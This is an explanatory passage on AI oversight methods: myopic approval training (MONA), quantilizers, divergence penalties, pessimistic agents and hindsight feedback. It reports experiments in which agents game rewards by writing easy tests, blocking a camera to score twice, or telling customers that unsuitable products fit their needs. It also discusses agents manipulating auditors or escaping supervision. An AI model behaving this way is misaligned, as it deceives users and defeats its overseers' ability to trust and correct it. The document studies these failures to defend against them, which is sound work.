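The agent receives only a number for each action, not the overseer's reasons. The director and her colleague might give the same numbers throughout training, because they disagree only about cases that never come up, such as a certified plan. The agent could learn to value good methods, good results or the number itself, and it might behave the same way in training in each case.

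In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes describes how strange an agent that cared only about approval would be. He imagines an employee who believes, every time he writes an email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then judge him at the gates of heaven on whether sending it would have been right. The employee doesn't care whether anyone reads the email. Even a lazy human employee isn't like this, since he knows he will have to face his boss next week.

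Byrnes expects such an agent to explain its proposals more and more elaborately, until the explanations become manipulative and, where the auditor can't check them, false. He still considers this much less bad than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that an agent under MONA has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by misleading a human rater.

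An agent may also learn to plan far ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that training an agent on one step at a time doesn't mean that it will think one step at a time. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. For any such approvals, there is an ordinary reward, added up over many steps, that makes the same behaviour best:

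r(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the director gives an action 8, the best action after it gets 6 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The first reward is 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6. The second is 6, which counts as 5.4 from the first step, so the total is 8 again. If working out long-term effects helps an agent do well under one scheme, it should help under the other. Under approval, it helps because the director bases her ratings on what she thinks will happen later.

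This doesn't make the two schemes equally risky in practice. The matching reward exists, but it is calculated from the director's approvals, and nobody would write it down as a target for an emergency department. Supporters of approval reply to Ngo that mistakes are milder under their scheme, much as Christiano argued.

Ngo doubts that an agent good enough to compete with others would keep this advantage, because the overseer would have to rate its actions by predicting their results. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the novel in detail, and the propaganda in her prediction persuades her to approve it. Ngo thinks that predictions too rough to persuade her would probably also be too rough for her to reward other detailed plans, such as one for building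 a rocket. The disagreement is largely about whether people can judge an action well without predicting its results in such detail.

Byrnes gives a different reason to expect long-term aims. An agent that thinks for a long time before each step practices planning, inventing strategies and predicting its auditor. It also forms expectations about the future, because the auditor's views about the future affect her ratings. Preferring certain futures will usually help the agent pass the next audit, so training may strengthen that preference. Audits can't reveal the preference as long as acting on it also earns the auditor's approval. If the agent later finds an unfamiliar way to get the future it prefers, such as escaping supervision, it may succeed in a single step, before anyone can correct it.

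Like Byrnes's objection about capability, this one may not apply to systems built on language models. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of process-based supervision Byrnes is discussing, thinks this kind of failure is possible under approval but noticeably less likely than harm from rewarding unintended results. Byrnes allows that approval might also make unwanted aims less likely than rewarding results would, but he would describe that as a claim that "outcome-based supervision is even worse".

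Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that an agent trained by a cautious overseer will itself be cautious, which is the idea these objections refute. They accept that an agent trained with MONA might still cheat over several steps because of a "character" its developers gave it. The objections don't affect the four premises, which concern what the overseer knows and what she should reward. An agent rewarded for results can form unwanted aims too, and its training may also reward harmful strategies directly.

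The objections matter most to someone who uses the restriction as a hedge, because she intends to lift it one day. Suppose the director's specification improves and she stops approving each step in advance. If the agent behaved well only to get approval, she can't predict from its good record under the restriction how it will behave once the restriction is lifted.

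## What staying close to known behaviour guarantees

An overseer who restricts an agent to methods she approves of can't say how much harm this prevents, because the amount depends on how well she judges those methods. Some researchers have proved how much protection a related precaution gives. It keeps the agent statistically close to a *reference behaviour*, which is a known distribution of actions, often human ones. Nobody has to judge particular plans or know which ones are harmful.

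### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the reference behaviour by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, with the actions people take more often more likely to be picked. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what people would do. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to things people sometimes do.

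Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference behaviour and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let C(a) be the action's hidden cost, the harm that the score R(a) misses, so that the true value V(a) is R(a) − C(a). Suppose that C(a) is never negative. The proof takes three steps:

1. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. It scales them by 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
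2. Multiplying both sides by C(a) gives Q(a)C(a) ≤ D(a)C(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions gives the quantilizer's expected hidden cost on the left, and 1/q times the reference's expected hidden cost on the right.

Suppose hospital staff, when asked for ways to shorten waits, would propose a certain harmful plan once in 1,000 times. This plan gets the highest score, but it does 1,000 units of hidden harm. No other plan does any hidden harm.

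| How the agent chooses | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates staff (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 |

The quantilizers' expected hidden cost reaches the bound here because the harmful plan scores highest. With q at 0.1, that cost is 9 higher than under imitation, so by the test in premise 4, quantilizing is better than imitation only if it raises the average score by more than 9.

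The quantilizer does all this without identifying the harmful plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The random apple will almost certainly be fine, whereas someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only from bad apples.

Taylor also showed that no other rule gives a better guarantee if the hidden cost could lie in any action, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a rule makes some action 50 times as likely as it is under the reference behaviour, all the hidden cost could lie in that action, and the rule would multiply the expected cost by 50. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible for any given limit on this factor. *when to use quantilization* points out that a common alternative, maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual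 actions, lacks this protection. An agent that does this tends to settle on one action, and if people take that action once in 1,000 times, the factor is 1,000.

### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound depends on how much harm people's usual behaviour already does. If the hospital's usual plans do hidden harm of 30 on average, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 might do 300. The medical reversals show that respected practices can be harmful, and a quantilizer may make those practices more common if they score well.

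The proof also assumes that the score misses no benefits. Suppose staff propose one plan with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another with a hidden cost of 1,000, each 10 per cent of the time. The two cancel out, so the staff's plans have no hidden cost on average. But if the harmful plan scores highest, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will choose it every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If an action's hidden benefit can't exceed some amount c, a weaker bound holds, but with q at 0.1 the guaranteed value falls by a further 9c. This case matters in the emergency department because aftercare is a hidden benefit.

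Repeated choices cause another problem. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, if the hospital's agent chooses afresh every hour with q at 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of three actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be under staff, and a sequence of five up to 100,000 times. The director could keep the factor at 10 by having the agent choose a plan for the whole week at once. She would then need to know how likely staff would be to follow each possible week-long plan, which is much harder to learn from records than what they do in an hour.

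Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the bound holds. The experiments are therefore better evidence against maximizing a flawed score than for choosing a quantilizer over an imitator.

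### How well the score tracks the true value

Taylor's bound holds however the score relates to what people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two are correlated as long as everyone behaves normally. They argue that designers pick a score because it goes with good results in the conditions they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short journey times if people drive as they usually do. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps of a highway, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the drivers behind them never got on.

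Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a score of this kind and ending up with less true value than the reference behaviour. This differs from Farquhar and colleagues' definition. An agent that registers patients late but improves the rosters enough to leave patients better off overall isn't reward hacking by the new definition, although the director would still object to the late registration. The new definition has the advantage of giving researchers a threshold they can measure and prove things about.

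Let ρ be the correlation between score and true value under the reference behaviour. Let ΔR and ΔV be the agent's gains over the reference in score and true value, each measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV ≥ (1/ρ) × [ΔR − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent has moved from the reference behaviour. It is the average, over the agent's behaviour, of each action's probability under the agent divided by its probability under the reference, minus 1. It is zero for a perfect imitator. A quantilizer that makes a single choice multiplies the probability of everything it might pick by 1/q, so its χ² is 1/q − 1.

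This lets us work out what the theorem guarantees for a quantilizer. Suppose the scores of the hospital's usual plans follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with the plans' true value.

| The agent picks from | Gain in score | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −4.13 |

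A negative number in the last column means that the agent could do harm, not that it will. If score and true value were related in the same way among the best-scoring plans as among the rest, picking from the top tenth would bring a true gain of 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4. But with the same overall correlation of 0.8, the top tenth could also be slightly worse than average, and the director can't tell which is the case from the correlation alone. If she wants a guarantee, she should stop at around the top quarter. With a correlation of 0.6 or less, no choice of q would guarantee any improvement in this example.

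Designers can also use the formula to decide how strongly to penalize an agent for moving away from the reference. The penalty should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the penalty keeps the agent close to the reference when the score is only weakly correlated with the true reward.

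To estimate ρ, the director has to judge the true value of a sample of ordinary plans. This brings back premise 2 in a milder form, since she never has to judge a novel strategy. If she overlooks the harm that ordinary plans do, she may overestimate the correlation and let the agent stray too far from known behaviour.

### Small changes that add up

Developers already use a penalty of this general kind on chatbots. It usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the agent's probabilities for each action with the starting model's. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. If an agent always does something the reference does once in 1,000 times, its KL divergence is about 7 and its chi-squared divergence is 999. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because it penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily.

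Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations the agent reaches, not only the actions it chooses in each one. Their example is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the score puts too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin each time, keeping every dose close to what the reference would have given, while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift barely increases a penalty based on doses but does increase one based on glucose levels. They prove that when actions have lasting effects, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee anything about true value.

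They compared the penalties in several simulated tasks, training five agents for each setting. The table gives the median true value at each penalty's best strength, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
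| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference behaviour it was supposed to improve on. The usual penalty on actions prevented this, but it brought no real improvement on the pandemic and glucose tasks. A fifth task used a chatbot that gives a single response, so there were no later situations to compare. On that task, chi-squared did slightly better than KL.

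Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true value, which an overseer in a hospital couldn't do. They found that their preferred penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, so the overseer would have more room for error. Staying close to the reference can also sacrifice a lot of true value. On the pandemic task, an agent trained directly on the true value scored −2.65, far better than any penalized agent.

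A chi-squared penalty may not be the best choice for every purpose. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a method in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It proves that a version with a different penalty can do better than a chi-squared penalty when the aim is to win comparisons between answers.

### Agents that assume the worst

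In a new situation, an agent may have no record of what people would do. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for this case in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent assumes the worst about anything it hasn't seen and sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a program already known to be safe.

The agent keeps many models of how the world works, each weighted by how well it has predicted events so far. It takes the most probable models until they make up a share β of the total weight, say 95 per cent. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any model in this group predicts. It then prefers the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

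The agent decides whether to defer by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. The mentor chooses the next action if it would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of it deferring falls towards zero.

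Their main safety result is that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Suppose the hospital has never closed its blood bank overnight. The correct model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until someone closes the blood bank overnight, and then predicts zero reward forever. Since nobody has done this, the two models have predicted equally well, and no evidence can rule the twin out. If β is high enough for the agent's group to include the twin, any plan that closes the blood bank overnight has a worst case of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or ask the mentor, even if nobody has told it that closing the blood bank is dangerous.

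The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the weight the agent gave the correct model at the start and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of that. Suppose w is 0.1 and c is 0.01. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. With β at 0.99999, it gives 99 per cent. An agent may therefore need to be extremely pessimistic before the guarantee means anything.

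An agent this cautious can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward, and the agent learns to favour the better one. But the proof applies to good and bad events alike, so the agent would also avoid being the first to try a helpful new treatment. The proof offers no protection against kinds of harm that have already happened, such as a clinic cancelling follow-up appointments to meet a target. If the mentor closes the blood bank once, the proof no longer covers the agent closing it.

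Nobody can build this agent for anything as complicated as a hospital, because it would have to weigh far too many models. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate. The proof that it catches up with its mentor also gives no time frame.

### Staying close to a model of people

No one knows the exact probabilities of human behaviour, so developers train a model to predict what people would do and use it as the reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model may hardly constrain an agent.

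One problem is that a good predictor has to allow for things people would never do. Suppose no nurse would falsify a patient's arrival time. The nurses' records can't prove this, so a model trained on them gives falsification a small probability. An agent that copies the model exactly will falsify times at that rate. Its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its KL divergence from the nurses is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

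New situations make this much worse. Suppose the hospital is about to open a second site, and two theories fit the existing records equally well. One is that staff will go on behaving normally after the opening. The other is that they will behave normally until the opening and then do whatever maximizes the recorded score. A careful predictor gives the second theory some weight, and the simpler the theory is to describe, the more weight it gets. Once the site opens, the agent can start behaving as the second theory predicts. Switching uses up some of its permitted KL divergence, but continuing uses almost none, because the predictor now assigns high probability to each further step in the same pattern.

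Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for switching depends on how simply a program could describe the score and the new event, among other things. The penalty doesn't depend on how safely people behaved in the training data. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and new ones will keep occurring for an extremely long time.

An experiment tested part of this argument using Mixtral, a language model, as both the reference and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. An agent with a limit of 10 can always do something that the reference would do about once in 22,000 times.

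With the limit at 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, which earned half marks. The agent used up much of its allowance early in the conversation, and staying silent after that used very little more. With the limit at 10, it did this less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the agent 85 per cent of the time at a limit of 10 and 89 per cent at a limit of 20.

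Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, which concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer could run. It also doesn't show that the highest-scoring behaviour is generally simple, which the theory requires.

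A chi-squared limit would restrict the switch much more than a KL limit. Always doing something that the model does once in 22,000 times has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000, compared with a KL divergence of 10. But the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues uses the correlation under the reference behaviour, which here is the model's. To estimate that correlation, the director would have to judge a sample of the model's plans. A plan that turns up once in 22,000 times probably won't be among the few hundred she looks at, even if it is harmful enough to change the correlation.

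Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor instead. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the person. Suppose one model has a triage nurse calling a doctor 70 per cent of the time and waiting 30 per cent of the time, while another puts both at 50 per cent. The predictor assigns 50 per cent to calling and 30 per cent to waiting, and the agent asks for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it. As long as the true description of the nurse is among the plausible models, keeping the agent close to this predictor restricts it at least as much as keeping it close to the nurse would.

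The agent asks for help less often as it learns. However, how to calculate this predictor in practice, even approximately, is an open question. Cohen and colleagues also expect the predictor to limit performance, and they aim for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" and avoids catastrophe.

### Likely plans and plans people can judge

Limiting an agent's statistical distance from human behaviour would not keep it to methods people can evaluate, even with a perfect record of that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this distance has no direct connection with how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is.

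Suppose doctors keep half of their frail elderly patients in overnight as a precaution. Some are safer in hospital, while others become confused, fall or catch an infection. Nobody has recorded how similar patients fared at home, so the director can't say whether keeping the next patient in will do more good than harm. Now suppose the agent suggests painting a line on the floor from the entrance to the X-ray room, which hospital staff would propose once in 100,000 times. The director can judge this in a minute, and she can paint over the line if it confuses people. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 could keep every frail patient in overnight, but it could suggest the line at most once in 10,000 times.

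It is also hard to know how tight to make the limit. Farquhar and colleagues note that the strength of a penalty is hard to choose if the overseer can't detect reward hacking when it happens, and that the fraction and reference distribution for a quantilizer are hard to set too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how hard an agent optimizes weakens all of its planning, good and bad alike, so the gain in safety is unlikely to justify the loss in capability. It is more favourable to training that ignores distant results, as MONA does.

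A statistical limit still works when the overseer judges badly. Suppose the director draws ten plans at random from the ones staff would propose, and chooses whichever she likes. She can only choose a plan that is among the ten, and the chance that a given plan is among them is at most ten times its reference probability. So if hidden costs are never negative, her expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the staff, even if she always chooses the worst plan drawn. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 has the same bound. In the earlier example, a director who chose the harmful plan whenever it was drawn would have an expected hidden cost of about 10, and one who recognised it half the time would have about 5.

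This protection depends on drawing the plans from what staff would propose. If the agent writes the ten plans itself, after being rewarded in training for winning her approval, all ten could be harmful. And if the plans come from staff, the painted line will almost never be among them.

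## Judging before acting compared with judging after the results

If the medical director wants ideas that her staff would almost never have, she has to let the agent propose them and then judge them, either before the agent acts or after she sees the results. Two groups of researchers have tested versions of this choice and seem to disagree. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that agents learned to cheat when training gave early actions credit for later rewards, but not when each action earned only its own reward and advance approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton found that a chatbot learned to mislead people when they rated it before the results were in, and became more honest when they saw simulated results before rating it.

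### How MONA treats later rewards

Suppose an agent takes a series of actions and earns the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the first action to raise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts the first action to raise only

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is the overseer's advance approval of the action.

In an online post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues explain why they want foresight to come from the overseer. Optimization strengthens any action that tends to precede a high reward, whether or not anyone knows why, but an overseer approves only actions she expects to be useful.

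Suppose the hospital's agent proposes moving the registration desk away from the entrance. Patients would register later, so every recorded wait would be shorter. Ordinary training would reward the move for next month's better figures. Under MONA, the move gets only the reward the director gives it when the agent proposes it. If she sees no reason for the move, she will give it little reward, even if she never works out how it would affect the recorded waits.

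Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for the action. Under ordinary training, each situation affects the next and training counts the reward in all of them, so the agent has a control incentive over every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only over the immediate reward, the approval and the situation that the action immediately brings about. The action still affects what happens later, but training gives the agent no credit for that.

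The MONA paper also proves that its method finds the course of action with the highest total reward if the overseer's approvals match the reward that course would go on to earn. That reward is the one the designer wrote, including any flaws. An overseer who perfectly predicted a flawed reward, and approved actions accordingly, would therefore teach the agent to cheat. Cutting off later rewards isn't enough to prevent this, so the overseer also has to approve actions because they make sense to her, not because she expects a high reward.

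### Tests that were too easy

In Farquhar and colleagues' main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote short computer programs. The model first read a problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its reward for this second step depended on the share of its own tests that the program passed. For the first step, another copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem.

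In one problem, the task is to write a program that checks whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always returns "true" passes them all, even though each test is correct.

The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose the agent can write a program that passes either eight of ten varied tests or all ten easy ones. Ignoring some small penalties, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 with varied tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with easy ones, so ordinary training favours easy tests. Under MONA, the first step, writing the tests, earns 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making the second step easier.

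Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. The agents under ordinary training learned to write easy tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. They earned a high observed reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests that training never used. MONA agents earned less observed reward but did much better on the separate tests.

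Both groups received the same feedback, so the difference came from how training handled later rewards. Both tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Developers sometimes reward each step of a model's work and assume that this prevents cheating. In this experiment, rewarding each step didn't prevent cheating when later rewards still counted towards earlier steps.

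However, the reward did not specifically encourage varied tests. The agents under MONA presumably wrote them because the model already tended to. A model with worse tendencies might have kept writing easy tests under MONA too, since the grader would not have penalized them.

The task with invented loan applications, described earlier, showed the same contrast between the two methods.

### A blocked camera

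Farquhar and colleagues used the third task to study longer sequences of actions. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and is supposed to push one of them into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the round when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for every other move. It can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

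Suppose the honest route takes 10 moves and the cheating route takes 30. The honest route earns 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91 and the cheating route earns 2 − 28 × 0.01 = 1.72, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how good each position would be for an agent that behaves as intended. With this approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box. The agent became more likely to cheat as the researchers lengthened the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action.

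They then added random errors to the approval. With more errors, the one-step agent failed to finish the task more often, and an agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating, but they could see whether it was blocking the camera. A director who lengthened the horizon to make up for her poor forecasts might not notice when her agent began to cheat.

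A shorter horizon isn't always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can find a good long-term strategy by chance, and it could find a cheat the same way. They think finding a cheat by chance is much less dangerous than searching for one, but because it can happen, they can't prove that MONA rules out any particular kind of cheat.

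### How far the experiments go

The two language model tasks lasted only two steps each, and all three tasks made cheating easy to produce and easy to see. A commenter on the post asked for tests on tasks that nobody had chosen for this purpose. Shah replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but had found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all. He expected it to be easier now, but most of the team had moved on to other projects.

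Gemini was already so good at these coding problems that training could hardly improve it, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the agent tried and learned.

Another commenter asked Shah whether the overseer could simply choose the actions itself. Shah replied that true performance rose under MONA, so the trained agent did better than the same model had before training. But in the coding task, the grader never received the agent's instruction to do badly, so some of the agent's improvement may have been a return to its normal ability.

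Some coding agents also tried the single-step cheat that MONA doesn't prevent, writing programs that recognised each test. This didn't increase their reward, because the designers had guarded against it in the ordinary way, by including a penalty for long programs in the reward.

In the camera task, the approval came from a calculation that already contained the right answer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing that calculation with an overseer that had to learn. He first checked the original result against data the DeepMind team had released, without repeating their longest training runs. In those data, the agent under ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of rounds and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the agent under MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

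Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple statistical models. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, and the other estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of rounds.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a capable agent or a cheating one. His overseer also learned from examples of cheating, and a hospital wouldn't have examples of a cheat that nobody had discovered.

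### A chatbot that sells televisions

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they liked. People usually judge the answers at the end of a conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang and colleagues argue that such a judgement is partly a forecast, and that a chatbot can make the forecast more optimistic without improving the outcome.

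They tested this in a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and can choose from three products. Only the chatbot can see the table of product features, so the customer has to ask it about them. The customer's *utility* is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the customer buys another suitable one for $1,250, the utility is 0.8.

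Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shop assistants, with a larger model playing the customer. In one version, the customer judged the service right after deciding what to buy. In the other, the customer first saw a simulated result showing whether the purchase met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, one assistant reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have made one. The assistant had learned to say that products met the requirement when they didn't. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was only 0.41, but average utility was 0.18. Advice about restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

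They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained assistants. The participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which measured regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
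| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two assistants almost equally. Their initial ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out. An overseer in their position would have had no reason to suspect that one assistant was much worse.

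The study was fairly narrow. It used ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from a few fixed questions and read answers the assistants had written beforehand. A language model supplied all the training feedback, and the 200 people only tested the finished assistants.

The simulated results didn't have to be very accurate. Utility was 0.12 when the small assistant's own model simulated them and 0.18 when the larger model did. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator never reads the sales conversation, so the assistant can't improve a simulated result by lying about the product. It could still gain by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates, but there are few such errors to exploit when the shop has a table of features.

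They also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the judge sees more of what follows. If rewards range from r_min to r_max, and the judge sees N further steps, then the error in comparing two courses of action is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

Suppose each step is a day, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. Two courses of action can then differ in value by at most 10. The error is at most 4.3 after 7 days and at most 0.38 after 30 days. But the bound shrinks this quickly only because γ gives later days so little weight. The patients at the English eye clinic lost their sight over two years, and with γ at 0.9 a harm that late would hardly count. A director who cares as much about next year as about next week would need a γ much closer to 1 and would have to wait much longer for the same accuracy.

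### Judges who can't see the mistake

The simulated customers had no way to look up the facts, but the people studied in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) could check the work they judged. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, checked a model's answers to questions about long passages. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with programming experience checked programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

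Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after RLHF. For the passages, they trained one model on ratings collected for that task and another on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
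|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The models had become better at inventing evidence and making consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

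These figures may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The shop experiments are now the better evidence that models act on this incentive, though the customers in those experiments couldn't check anything.

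An overseer might also worry about how well a capable agent could argue for its proposals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and several groups of people changed opinions on British political questions. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

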